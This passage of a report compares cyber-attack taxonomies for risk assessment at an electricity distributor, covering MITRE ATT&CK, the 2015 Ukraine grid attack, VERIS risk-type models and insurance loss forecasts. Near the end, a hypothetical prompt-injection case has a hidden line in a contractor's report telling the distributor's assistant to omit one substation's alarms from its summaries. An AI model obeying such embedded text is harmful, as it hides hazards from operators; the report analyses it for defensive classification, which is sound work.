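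MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques in the industrial part of version 20, released on 13 October 2026. It also lists 53 mitigations, 18 kinds of asset and 10 campaigns (sets of related intrusions), including new ones against US water utilities. Nine of the tactics cover the intrusion itself: getting in (initial access), running malicious code, keeping a foothold, gaining higher permissions (privilege escalation), avoiding detection, exploring the network, moving between computers, gathering data, and sending commands to the compromised machines. The other three are the two industrial tactics and impact, which is the harm the attacker wants to cause. In June 2026, MITRE listed 14 techniques under inhibit response function, the most of any tactic, and only 2 under privilege escalation. The total across all tactics was 94, with some techniques counted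 more than once because they serve several goals. A stolen password, for instance, can help an attacker both move between computers and stay in the network.

The impact tactic, which had 12 techniques in June, is closest to what a risk assessor means by a risk type. Six of these techniques concern what operators can see (view) or do (control).

| | View | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Denial (temporary) | Readings stop during a flood of messages and return afterwards | Operators can't send commands until the flood ends |
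| Loss (lasting) | Screens stay blank until someone repairs equipment on site | Breakers ignore the control room even after the attacker has left |
| Manipulation | Screens show a healthy line that is in fact overloaded | The attacker opens breakers |

The other six are damage to property, theft of operational information, loss of availability, loss of productivity and revenue, loss of protection, and loss of safety. Protection here means automatic equipment that limits the effects of a fault, such as a relay that disconnects a power line. Loss of safety means the attacker has disabled the systems that keep a process from becoming dangerous.

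These categories draw distinctions that matter to operators and that the CIA properties miss. Under CIA, a blank screen and an unresponsive breaker are both losses of availability. An operator with a blank screen can telephone a substation and ask for readings, but one whose breakers don't respond has to send an engineer. Manipulation of view may be the worst of the six because nobody knows there is anything to fix. In a simulated water process, Duque Anton and colleagues opened a valve that should have been shut while its sensor kept reporting it as closed, and the tank filled too slowly.

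The impact categories overlap, however. Almost any serious attack on a distributor also costs it revenue, so the category "loss of productivity and revenue" distinguishes very few attacks from others.

### The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power distributors

The December 2015 attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors is a good test of both schemes because several organisations investigated it in detail and published their findings. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the sequence from public accounts. The attackers probably first gained access through phishing emails with malicious Word and Excel files, perhaps as early as May 2014. They then spent months collecting passwords and exploring the networks.

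At about 3:30 pm on 23 December 2015, operators at one distributor saw their cursors moving by themselves and opening substation breakers. The attackers used the same method at a second distributor half an hour later. At the third, they sent commands directly to the software that manages the distribution network. In total, they opened breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

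The attackers had also prepared for the operators' response. They overwrote the firmware (the built-in software) of the converters that link the control centre's network to older substation equipment, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. They scheduled the backup power supplies for telephone and data systems to shut down, flooded one company's call centre with calls, and used a program called KillDisk to make computers unusable. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. Two months later, the companies were still operating those substations manually.

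Howard's scheme gives a short record of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, and some of the entries fit poorly. MITRE's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023) attributes the campaign to the Sandworm Team, which the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence. The objective was presumably political gain, but Howard defines spies as attackers who want information and terrorists as attackers who want to cause fear, so neither label suits a state that switches off a neighbour's electricity. Under Howard's rule about tools, an analyst would record BlackEnergy, the attackers' modular malware, as a toolkit and leave out the mouse clicks that cut the power, because those are user commands, a simpler category.

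The result is even harder to classify. KillDisk and the firmware changes corrupted information, and the calls denied service. But the attackers opened the breakers using control software that was working perfectly. Howard has no category for the blackout itself, and the closest literal match for this use of the software is "theft of service", which he defines as unauthorised use that does not degrade the service for others.

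ATT&CK gives a much fuller record of the campaign. MITRE lists 20 industrial techniques for it and 17 from the catalogue for office networks. The industrial techniques include manipulation of control, denial of control, loss of control and loss of availability, which cover both the blackout and the blocked recovery. Operators can also look up mitigations for each technique, which Howard's categories do not provide.

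Idaho National Laboratory mapped the same attack to the same catalogue and listed 21 techniques, of which only 13 match MITRE's industrial list. The two lists contain 28 different techniques in total, so fewer than half appear in both. Some of the differences are harmless. Four of Idaho's eight extra techniques, such as the phishing attachment, have counterparts in MITRE's list for office networks, and Idaho's "network connection enumeration" means much the same as MITRE's "remote system discovery". But Idaho also recorded data destruction as a separate technique, while MITRE's industrial list mentions KillDisk only as a cause of denial of control. Idaho classified loss of control as inhibiting the response, although it is an impact in the catalogue. Specialists made both lists at leisure from public reports, and a distributor's staff would probably agree less often in the week after an attack.

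Neither list includes denial or loss of view, although both include blocked reporting messages. An analyst searching past cases for operators who couldn't see the state of their systems would miss this one.

Counting each technique also exaggerates some parts of the attack. Six of MITRE's 20 industrial entries describe the overwriting of the converters' firmware: blocked commands, blocked reports, blocked serial communication, altered firmware, denial of control and denial of service. Another six describe the opening of the breakers, so two actions account for 12 entries. An assessor who treated each entry as a separate event would greatly overcount attacks on control systems.

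The number of incidents is also uncertain. SecurityWeek, reporting an analysis by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, described the blackout as part of a longer campaign. In May 2014 the attackers sent phishing emails to one of the distributors and to all six state railway operators, and in August they targeted five regional governments. By Howard's definition, the campaign could be one incident or several, depending on how similar the sites and techniques have to be. An assessor estimating the yearly chance that a distributor loses power probably shouldn't count the three companies as independent cases, since the same people attacked them on the same afternoon.

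Both schemes' categories leave out some of what the distributor most needs to know. The number of customers affected and the length of the outage are in the text that accompanies MITRE's entries, where they are hard to add up. The engineers' manual switching, which kept the outage to six hours, has no category because the categories cover only what the attackers did. Nearly all of MITRE's industrial entries rest on two investigations, one by Booz Allen Hamilton and one by E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, published as *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). If both investigations overlooked a step, it is missing from the catalogue.

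The laboratory used the technique list mainly for early warning. It judged that 10 of the 21 techniques were used before the outage and left 48 observable traces, 34 of which staff would have been likely to notice. That number is probably too high, because analysts can spot traces more easily when they already know how an attack ended. Even detecting a trace may not be enough to stop an attack. In the May 2014 phishing campaign, 16 of 52 antivirus products detected the malicious file, but the infection still went ahead.

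### From a list of techniques to a risk score

A list of attack techniques does not include likelihoods or losses. *Assessing Cyber Risk in Cyber-Physical Systems Using the ATT&CK Framework* (Amro, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2023) added these using failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a standard procedure from reliability engineering in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the effects and rank them. According to *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (Maynard, Cherdantseva and colleagues, 2025), Amro and colleagues combined FMECA with parts of ATT&CK and applied the combination to the communication architecture of an autonomous passenger ship. They produced metrics for estimating the impact of each risk and a set of countermeasures.

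FMECA's best-known ranking is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

Each factor is usually scored from 1 to 10. To apply the factors to ATT&CK, an assessor takes one asset at a time, picks the techniques that could affect it, and scores each technique as if it were a way for the asset to fail. Part of the distributor's table might look like this, with made-up scores.

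| Technique and asset | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious firmware on substation converters | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |
| Unauthorised commands to breakers | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Flood of calls to the customer line | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

Working from the catalogue helps engineers consider more kinds of attack than they would starting from a blank sheet. Engineers who have spent their careers dealing with worn bearings may not think of firmware as something an attacker would rewrite until they see it listed. The mitigations listed with each technique also give them a starting point for planning defences.

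The arithmetic is weaker because the scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 may be much worse than a severity of 7. Suppose 8 means a loss of $60 million and 7 means $6 million, and occurrence scores of 3 and 2 mean yearly chances of 0.5% and 0.2%. The expected yearly loss is then $300,000 for the commands and $12,000 for the firmware, which is 25 times as much for the commands even though they have the lower priority number.

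The detection score can also make the priority number misleading. An alarm that reports any change of firmware might lower the difficulty of detection from 8 to 3 and the priority number from 112 to 42. Converters that refuse unsigned firmware might lower the occurrence from 2 to 1 and the priority number to 56. The alarm lowers the number more, but if it sounds just as the converter stops working, it is too late to prevent the failure and engineers still have to drive to the substation.

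Scoring techniques one at a time also hides how they depend on each other. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a clerk to open an attachment, then a 40% chance of stealing an engineer's password, then a 30% chance of reaching the control network, the whole chain succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. A second login factor that cut the password step to 4% would lower this to 0.6%. But stealing a password harms nobody by itself, so an assessor could easily rate its severity low and rank it near the bottom of the table.

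Attack trees can represent such chains with a "sequential AND", which marks steps that must all happen in a set order. Maynard and colleagues converted nine such trees for attacks on industrial systems, including the Ukrainian one, to the format of an incident response playbook, the list of steps that staff follow after an intrusion. An analyst can switch one step of the attack on or off and see how this affects the operations that depend on it. This would show the value of the second login factor, if someone can supply the probabilities.

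ATT&CK is not much help with occurrence scores, which still depend on the assessor's judgement. Its ten industrial campaigns are too few to estimate frequencies from, and it doesn't count the operators who were never attacked or who stopped an attack early. An entry shows that a technique is possible and that someone has probably used it.

### Reviews that compare taxonomies

Derbyshire and colleagues (2018) compared well-known attack taxonomies by checking them against preset criteria and using them to classify selected real attacks. According to Pöhn and Hommel's *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024), the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), another MITRE catalogue, did better than the others, and several taxonomies left out the human element. That omission is serious, since the Ukrainian intrusion probably began with employees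 opening attachments. Classifying real attacks is the most convincing part of the comparison because it can expose problems that are hard to see in the scheme alone. CAPEC is still not necessarily the right choice for an operator. Pöhn and Hommel point out that its patterns come from software design and that not all attacks follow them.

Svitlychnyi and Tkachov (2025), in *Research of Modern Methods of Classification of Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, used a different standard, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which divides an organisation's security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. They rated 11 works on each function as strong, moderate or partial, where "partial" means little or no coverage. Between five and eight works were strong on each of the first four functions, but all 11 were only partial on respond and recover. A work that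 tests defences against ATT&CK's industrial techniques was strong on protect and detect and moderate on govern and identify.

The weakness in response and recovery is believable, because attack taxonomies describe what attackers do rather than what defenders do afterwards. Maynard and colleagues found a matching gap in defenders' response playbooks, citing an analysis of 1,217 playbooks in which risk did not feature.

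Svitlychnyi and Tkachov's ratings are rough. In the text, they rate several works "moderate–strong" on some function, but the summary table lists all of these as "strong". It also lists the single "partial–moderate", for one work's help with incident response, as "partial". The differences between works therefore look sharper in the table than in the text. The 11 works are also a mixed group that includes a set of security metrics and a survey of machine-learning defences. Svitlychnyi and Tkachov assessed how well each work would fit into a company's security programme. They did not classify any attacks or test whether two analysts would classify an attack the same way.

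Other reviewers draw conclusions about risk directly from the literature. In *Cyber Warfare and Cyber Terrorism Threats Targeting Critical Infrastructure*, Naidoo and Jacobs narrowed 405 articles down to 44 and sorted the attacks in them by method, weapon, vulnerability, target and impact. They identified electrical power supply as the most vulnerable target. But their charts count how many articles mention each target, and researchers have written a great deal about power grids, partly because of the attacks on Ukraine's grid. Such counts reflect what academics study more than what attackers do, and would be a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

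### Why sectors keep building their own

In *Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures*, Castanon Remy and Xu (2025) present a taxonomy for satellites and the ground stations that control them, because existing frameworks don't fully cover the threats satellite operators face, which include missiles, lasers and jamming. ATT&CK describes attacks on computer networks on Earth. SPARTA, a similar framework from the Aerospace Corporation, covers cyber-attacks on spacecraft but mentions physical attacks only briefly.

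The taxonomy has three families: counterspace attacks, such as hitting a satellite with a projectile; electromagnetic attacks, which interfere with signals; and cyber-attacks. It divides each family by the attacker's objective and then by the means, to stay compatible with ATT&CK's tactics and techniques.

A catalogue of computer intrusions would miss an attack that deceives a satellite navigation receiver, because the attacker does not log in to anything, steal a password or run any code on the receiver. A receiver works out its position from at least four satellite signals, which it picks when it starts up. The attacker first drowns out those signals with noise until the receiver can no longer find its position and restarts. During the restart, the attacker transmits false navigation signals at higher power than the real ones, and the receiver picks the false signals and calculates a wrong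 position from them.

Castanon Remy and Xu also record each attack's entry point, where the attacker gets in, and its impact point, where the effect shows. For the deceived receiver, the entry point is the radio link and the impact point is the user's equipment. For a phishing email to a ground station's operator, the impact point may be in orbit.

The taxonomy has some of the same faults as its predecessors. It puts high-altitude nuclear explosions under "disruption", although it says they destroy the satellite's electronics. Malware appears under three objectives, so an analyst has to know what the attacker wanted, and Howard found that information missing from the records. The taxonomy also mixes observed attacks with conceivable ones. Castanon Remy and Xu cite real cases of email-based attacks on aerospace companies, but they also include attacks through malicious websites and social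 networks, for which they know of no incidents. Including both is sensible for planning, as long as nobody treats the length of the list as a measure of risk.

Similar reasoning has led specialists in other fields to build new taxonomies. Pöhn and Hommel reviewed dozens of general and specialised taxonomies, found none adequate for attacks on systems that manage logins and identities, and built their own. Each new taxonomy fits its sector better but makes attacks harder to compare across sectors. A city that uses three different taxonomies to classify attacks on its power, water and buses can't easily tell whether the same group is attacking all three.

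MITRE has tried an easier solution for sectors that use different names for the same device, which is a frequent problem. In version 18, it added a "related assets" field to help users refer to the device consistently. This works when the sectors differ only in vocabulary. It would not have helped with the navigation receiver, because the missing item there was a method of gaining access.

The falsified weather feed, which the distributor could not classify with its Scheme B, raises the same problem, because the first column of a record that begins with initial access would be empty. Castanon Remy and Xu distinguish the entry point, which here is the weather service's data, from the impact point, which is the planners' forecast. Knowing both is enough for the distributor to see that it should check the feed against a second source, but does not show whether the model itself is still sound.

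## What incident data show about risk types

There are far more records of incidents from organisations of every kind than industrial campaigns in ATT&CK. Several research groups have sorted thousands of these incidents into risk types, enough to check whether an event's type helps an assessor estimate how often such events happen and how much they cost.

### Disruption and exploitation

*Classifying Cyber Events*, by Charles Harry and Nancy Gallagher of the University of Maryland, proposes a taxonomy that sorts events only by their effect on the target. It first separates disruption of the victim's work from exploitation, in which the attacker takes information. It then divides disruption by which part of the victim's IT was most affected, and exploitation by where the attacker found the information.

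| Group | Subtype | Typical case | Events, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive | Message manipulation | Defaced website, hijacked Twitter account | 433 |
| Disruptive | External denial of service | Flood from outside the victim's network | 263 |
| Disruptive | Data attack | Deleted, altered or encrypted files | 14 |
| Disruptive | Internal denial of service | Router reset by an intruder | 11 |
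| Disruptive | Physical attack | Opened breakers, overheated furnace | 4 |
| Exploitive | Application servers and end hosts (two subtypes) | Theft from a database or a laptop | About 1,530 |
| Exploitive | Sensors | Theft from a shop's card reader | About 90 |
| Exploitive | Network infrastructure | Theft from a router | 70 |
| Exploitive | Data in transit | Eavesdropping on a wireless hotspot | 20 |

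The flood of traffic that reached the distributor's control-room server from a billing computer would be an internal denial of service. If it had come from the internet, it would be external, and the distributor's internet provider could help filter it.

To test the scheme, Harry and Gallagher searched English-language news, blogs and security companies' pages and found 3,355 possible events. They dropped 909 reports that discussed attacks only in general terms and 15 that described an attacker's tactics without giving the effect on the victim. When one attack had two effects, they counted two events. That left 2,431, of which about 70% were exploitive. (Their yearly counts give 731 disruptive events and their subtypes add up to 725, a small discrepancy they don't explain.)

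They report that every event fitted exactly one subtype. They had already removed events with unknown effects and split those with several effects, which made this result likely. They don't report having a second person label the same events, so the study doesn't test whether two analysts would agree.

The counts are most useful for common events. More than 95% of the events in retail and in hotels and restaurants were exploitive, compared with 53% in government, so the overall average would be badly wrong for these sectors. The counts are much less useful to a power distributor concerned about physical attacks, which made up only four of the 2,431 events. Even if the press had reported every case, four events in three years would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.4 a year. Harry and Gallagher use the 2015 Ukrainian blackout as their example of a physical attack,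 and if they counted the three distributors separately, that attack would account for three of the four events.

Utilities and transport each had fewer than 3.8% of the events, but this may reflect gaps in reporting as much as safety. Harry and Gallagher note that Maryland requires companies to tell residents about stolen personal data but not about a defaced website. The count of 14 data attacks in three years also looks too low, since they say that a single piece of malware, NotPetya, caused thousands of data attacks in 2017.

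### Ten types from the VERIS database

VERIS is a standard vocabulary for recording security incidents, developed by the telecommunications company Verizon. The VERIS Community Database applies it to publicly disclosed breaches. Kure, Islam and Mouratidis (2022), in *An Integrated Cyber Security Risk Management Framework and Risk Predication*, used this database to train models that predict risk types for operators of critical infrastructure. There are ten types:

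- crimeware (malware used for ordinary crime)
- cyber-espionage
- denial of service
- lost and stolen assets
- miscellaneous errors
- payment card skimmers
- point of sale (attacks on shop tills)
- privilege misuse
- web applications
- everything else

*Asset Criticality and Risk Prediction for an Effective Cyber Security Risk Management*, a companion paper by Kure, Islam and colleagues with the same results, describes the data in more detail. The sample had 7,834 incidents, each described by yes-or-no features such as "ransomware" or "former employee". The researchers sorted these features into four groups and trained seven kinds of model on each group separately. Accuracy is the share of test incidents that a model labelled correctly.

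| Input | What it records | Best accuracy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the attacker hit, such as a database or a disk drive | 95% | 4% |
| Techniques | What the attacker did, such as guessing passwords | 80% | 4% |
| Threat actor | Who did it and why | 79% | 3% |
| Controls | How the organisation discovered and handled the incident | 40% | 3% |

The 95% came from logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature that is present. A model can be that accurate and still fail completely on some types. Kure and colleagues say that their best asset models never identified point-of-sale or web-application incidents, so an operator worried mainly about its web applications would get no warning from them. Suppose those two types made up 5% of the test incidents and the model got all the others right. Its accuracy would be 95%, but it would find every incident of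 eight types and none of the other two, so the average detection rate across the ten types would be 80%.

The "everything else" type causes a different problem. When the input was controls, every model predicted this type for every incident. Their accuracy of about 39% must therefore be the share of test incidents that were "everything else", and the models had learned nothing from the controls. Even a correct prediction of "everything else" is of little use to an operator, because no particular defence goes with it.

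The neural network was right only 3 or 4% of the time, far less often than a model that always answered "everything else" and less often than random guessing among ten types (10%). This points to a mistake in the setup rather than a weakness of neural networks. The researchers used a sigmoid function for the network's output, which gives a number between 0 and 1, but the risk types are numbered from 1 to 10. If the network had only one output, it could never have predicted a type above 1. That is a guess, but it would explain the low accuracy.

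Other figures seem to contradict each other. Naive Bayes, a simple model, reached 63% using threat actors, apparently while predicting only espionage and privilege misuse. Those two types would then have to make up at least 63% of the incidents, which is impossible if "everything else" makes up 39%. Perhaps the models also predicted types that the text doesn't list, or each percentage covers only the types listed beside it. In the second case, the 95% would leave out the types that the model missed.

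The same paper later reports 79% accuracy for controls and only 39% for a model given all the inputs together. A decision tree that reaches 93% from assets alone should not lose more than half its accuracy when it receives extra information. The most likely explanation is that someone mislabelled a set of results, so the earlier 40% figure may not be the accuracy for controls.

The asset features record what the attacker hit, which an operator learns only after the incident. Some of them also nearly determine the incident type. For example, a stolen laptop is a lost or stolen asset almost by definition, and an attack on a shop till is a point-of-sale attack. Verizon's *Incident classification* describes the types as clusters of similar incidents, drawn from records that can hold more than 2,400 values each, so the models were recovering a label from part of the record that had produced it.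 Even if the 95% is correct, a distributor could not use this result to predict which type of attack to expect next year, though the models could save an analyst some filing.

Kure and colleagues break down the results by type only for k-nearest neighbours, a method that assigns each incident the most common type among the known incidents most similar to it. Its overall accuracy was 57.6%. It identified 71% of web-application incidents, but only 26% of the incidents it labelled as that type were correct. Every incident it labelled as crimeware was correct, but it missed nearly half of the crimeware cases. These figures are less impressive than 95%, but they are more useful because an operator can see which labels to trust.

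### The Nigerian power distributor

Kure and colleagues tried their framework at a Nigerian electricity distributor with at least 30,000 customers. An employee who monitored the SCADA system at one branch had opened a Word attachment disguised as a medical report about the employee's sick son. Malware spread through the network, and the intruders collected passwords, copied files about the control system and kept their access through a virtual private network. The branch's power supply became unstable, and a blackout lasted up to two weeks.

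To protect its other branches, the company had its staff score each asset from 1 to 5 on five security goals: confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and conformance. A set of 125 if-then rules combined the five scores into one rating. The SCADA system got the top score for both availability and integrity, but low scores for other goals reduced its rating to 3, or "medium critical". The databases were rated 4, or "highly critical". This order is strange for a company that had just lost power for two weeks, and it results from counting confidentiality and accountability when rating equipment whose main purpose is to keep the electricity on.

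In a workshop, staff then picked the relevant risk types from the VERIS list. The incident they were trying to prevent fits that list badly. The malicious attachment suggests crimeware and the copied files suggest espionage, but none of the ten types is specific to loss of control over equipment.

The framework calculates the level of a risk as the usual product of likelihood and impact. Likelihood is an average of ratings for the attacker and the vulnerability, and impact is an average of ratings for the five security goals. The formula doesn't use the predicted risk type, so the score is the same whether or not the prediction is right. Kure and colleagues report that the company's staff found the framework very effective, but they don't compare its predictions with later incidents at the company.

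### Verizon's revision of the types

Verizon had already dropped four of the ten types when this paper appeared. It had introduced them in 2014 as nine patterns plus "everything else". In *Incident Classification Patterns* (2021), Verizon retired crimeware, cyber-espionage, point of sale and payment card skimmers, and added social engineering and system intrusion. It said in a 2022 version that it had overhauled the patterns because attacks and threats had changed.

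The new set covered 99.3% of the breaches Verizon analysed that year. High coverage is easy to achieve with a broad category, and system intrusion is very broad. Verizon (2021) defines it as more complex attacks that typically involve numerous steps, which would describe the Ukrainian blackout, the Nigerian one and a great deal of ransomware. System intrusion's share of breaches rose from 36% in 2024 to 53% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Placing a breach in such a large category gives an assessor little information about it.

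The revision also makes it hard to follow trends. Verizon warns that a pattern may keep its name but cover different incidents, so "miscellaneous errors" in 2021 may not mean what it did in 2014. A distributor that counted such errors over ten years could find a rise or fall that came only from the new definition. To avoid this, it would have to reclassify all the original records under one set of rules.

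### Forecasting losses by type

Risk types matter to insurers because they have to set prices before losses happen. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, tested seven classifications on a commercial database of cyber losses from 2008 to 2021. The database contains 165,545 events, but only about 4,300 have a recorded dollar loss.

The researchers fitted a model to losses from 2008 to 2012 and used it to forecast losses in 2013. They then moved the five-year window forward one year at a time, forecasting the following year's losses, up to 2021. A classification could therefore do well only if it helped forecast losses that the model had not seen.

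Each forecast was a range of possible losses with probabilities attached. The researchers considered only losses above a threshold near the median, and described the amount above the threshold with a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *y*/μ)^(−τ)

Here μ sets the scale and τ sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With μ at $1 million and τ at 1, one loss in ten exceeds the threshold by more than $9 million, and one in a hundred by more than $99 million. When τ is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because rare giant losses keep pushing it up as more data are collected. Malavasi and colleagues say this is typical of cyber losses. Their model let μ and τ vary with the company's size, its industry, the year and a few other facts. They then added the risk types to see whether the forecasts improved.

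Malavasi and colleagues compared forecasts using a scoring rule that penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that a loss will be below $1 million, another gives 60%, and the loss turns out to be $5 million. The penalties at the $1 million mark are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.6² = 0.36. The rule adds up these penalties over every possible amount. They adapted it to handle infinite averages, and also ran versions that gave extra weight to small, medium or large losses.

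The table compares each classification with a model that had no risk types and with one that assigned four types at random, putting extra weight on large losses. A value above 1.64 means that the classification did significantly better, at the 5% level.

| Classification | How it sorts losses | Against no types | Against random types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen | Detailed event types | 1.47 | 1.47 |
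| Romanosky | Four broad event types | 2.28 | 4.93 |
| Eling | Cebula and Young's four sources of risk | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| Tail | Statistical fit to large losses | 1.54 | 1.74 |
| Body | Statistical fit to ordinary losses | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| Frequency and severity | Risk matrix, updated each period | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Type and importance | Event type and industry, updated each period | 1.81 | 1.15 |

Five of the seven classifications did no better than having no types, and five did no better than random types. Only Romanosky's scheme, which divides events into privacy violations, data breaches, phishing and skimming, and security incidents, passed both comparisons. Its success may be luck, because there were 112 tests (seven classifications, two comparisons, four weightings and two scoring rules), and about six would pass at the 5% level if no classification had any value. Extreme losses don't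 seem to explain the failures, because removing the largest losses did not improve the results.

The sample may have been too small for some of these tests. In simulations, the version that weights all losses equally never detected a real advantage, even with 5,000 losses, and the actual forecasts covered only 1,380. Malavasi and colleagues estimate that insurers would need another 40 to 50 years of data. The version that emphasises large losses detected the simulated advantage every time with only 100 losses, so a small sample is less likely to explain its failures to detect an advantage in the actual forecasts.

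The published formula measures error, so lower scores should be better, but the paper treats higher scores as better. The printed formula may only be missing a minus sign. If the calculations contain the same mistake, the main finding would still hold because most classifications would still fail to improve the forecasts, but Romanosky's, which appears to improve them, would fail too.

### Why types can help with frequency but not size

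Malavasi and colleagues conclude that risk types are useful for estimating how often events happen, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that the test supported the classifications in every case, but their own table shows a clear difference from the model without types in only four of the nine years (2013, 2014, 2016 and 2017). The test can also show only that two sets of frequencies differ, not which is closer to the truth.

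The conclusion is plausible all the same. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, explain the standard way of splitting the problem, which assumes that the number of events and their size are independent:

expected total loss = expected number of events × expected size of each

Risk type can indicate how common a kind of loss is without indicating how large a particular loss will be. The database has 963 recorded losses from malicious data breaches and 94 from lost or stolen data, a tenfold difference that matters to insurers. But the average losses are similar, at $19 million and $23 million, and losses vary enormously within each type. Half of the lost-or-stolen cases cost less than $220,000, so a few very large losses must account for nearly all of the $23 million average. A loss can range from thousands to hundreds of millions of dollars depending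 on details that the risk type leaves out, such as how many records were on a stolen disk.

An insurer can therefore use one model of loss size for all risk types and adjust its prices by how often each type occurs, as Malavasi and colleagues recommend. Separating frequency from loss size is imperfect because a company with weak security probably suffers both more attacks and worse ones, as Awiszus and colleagues note.

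### Losses that insurance data leave out

A power distributor can't simply use the insurers' method. Of the roughly 4,300 losses, only six fall under "industrial controls and operations". Those six have an average of $31 million and a median of $2 million, but they are too few to estimate how the largest losses are distributed. Frequency is just as hard to estimate, so risk types are of little help in predicting how often the attacks that infrastructure operators fear most will occur.

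The database also records what an event cost the company, but most of the harm from a blackout falls on other people. Suppose 225,000 homes lose power for six hours, as in Ukraine, and each would have used 6 kilowatt-hours in that time, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The distributor loses about $200,000 in sales. If each household would have paid $20 to avoid the outage, the customers lose $4.5 million, not counting the effects on hospitals, water pumps or traffic lights. The prices are made up, but the gap would be large at any realistic prices.

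Harry and Gallagher (2019), in *An Effects-Centric Approach to Assessing Cybersecurity Risk*, make a similar objection to methods that measure risk by a company's financial loss. A manager using such a method might not fix a flaw in an assistant's computer because losing that computer would cost little. But an intruder could use the computer to reach a SCADA system, with serious consequences for everyone who depends on the service. Harry and Gallagher also object to giving all devices of the same kind the same score, since a router that serves the main production line matters more than one that serves the personnel department.

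The distributor would do better to estimate severity from its own network than from a risk type. Its engineers know which breakers an intruder could open from a given server, how many homes those breakers supply and how long a crew would take to reach them. They can use this to work out the size of a blackout that has never happened, which can't be found in a table of past losses.

They would also have to look beyond their own company. Awiszus and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk: those that strike one firm at a time, those that strike many firms with a common weakness, and those that spread from firm to firm, as a computer worm does. Ordinary insurance mathematics can handle the first two, but the third needs a model of how the firms are connected. If neighbouring electricity distributors all use the same make of relay, one flaw could black out a whole region, and crews that would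 normally help each other would all be busy in their own areas.

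## Arguments over whether attacks on models fit the old categories

Most incidents in the VERIS and insurance data involve an intruder, a flood of traffic, a lost device or an employee's mistake. An attack on a machine-learning model may involve none of these, and researchers disagree about whether such attacks need their own categories.

### Four attacks on a distributor's models

Suppose the electricity distributor suffers four attacks:

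- Evasion: A bakery owner steals power by running a cable around the meter, but only at hours when the remaining readings still look ordinary to the distributor's meter-fraud detector.
- Poisoning: A company that supplies past consumption records alters them before the load forecaster's yearly retraining, and the forecaster learns to expect low demand on cold evenings.
- Extraction: The distributor sells access to a model that predicts transformer failures. A competitor with a paid account sends it 50,000 queries and trains a copy on the answers.
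- Prompt injection: A contractor's maintenance report contains a hidden line telling the distributor's assistant to leave one substation's alarms out of its summaries.

The table gives each attack a CIA property, an entry for each of the nine SFR attributes, and one of the ten risk types that Kure and colleagues took from VERIS. The assignments are this report's own illustration, and another analyst might change several of them. An unlabeled cell is clear, meaning that one entry fits well. "Forced" means the entry stretches the category or several entries fit equally well, and "empty" means nothing useful fits.

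| | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA property | Integrity | Integrity | Confidentiality | Forced: integrity of the summary or availability of the alarms |
| Objective | Steal power | Make planners buy too little power | Get a model without developing one | Hide trouble at a substation |
| Origin | A customer's building | A data supplier | A customer's account | A contractor |
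| Speed | Slow: months of readings | Slow: takes effect at retraining | Slow: months of queries | Forced: nothing happens until someone asks for a summary |
| Means | A cable and a timer | Altered records | A script that sends queries | A sentence in a report |
| Vulnerability | Forced: design error or unknown error | Input validation error | Empty | Forced: input validation, origin validation or design error |
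| Asset | The detector | Forced: the records or the forecaster | The model | Forced: the assistant or the operator who reads its summary |
| Activity | Readings that look ordinary | Delivery of false records | 50,000 queries | Delivery of the report |
| State effect | Forced: a suspicion score that is too low | Wrong parameters | Empty | The contractor's instruction in the model's input |
| Performance effect | Missed theft | Low forecasts on cold evenings | Empty | A summary without the alarms |
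| Risk type | Empty: "everything else" | Forced: privilege misuse | Forced: cyber-espionage | Forced: web applications or privilege misuse |

Of the 44 cells, 30 are clear, ten are forced and four are empty. Most of the clear cells describe the attacker. In the rows for objective, origin, speed, means and activity, 19 of the 20 cells are clear, but an analyst could fill in those rows just as easily for a burglary. In the other four SFR rows, which describe the system, only eight of the 16 cells are clear. None of the four risk types is clear.

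The vulnerability row matters most for choosing a repair, but it has only one clear entry. Ye's list of vulnerability types ends with "unknown error", so an analyst can nearly always fill in the row. But an engineer can't work out what to fix from that entry, just as they can't from "everything else" among the risk types.

Extraction leaves three SFR cells empty. The model that was copied works exactly as before, so there is no effect on its state or performance to record. Espionage fits SFR badly for the same reason. The vulnerability cell is empty because the service answered a paying customer, as the distributor intended.

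The CIA properties give clear results in three of the four cells, but they don't separate evasion from poisoning. Both count as a loss of integrity, although the bakery's detector may need no repair after evasion, while the poisoned forecaster has to be taken out of service.

### Attacks that need no defect

In the older vocabulary, an attack can do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, which engineers can in principle find and remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, often work because the model has learned something true about its data.

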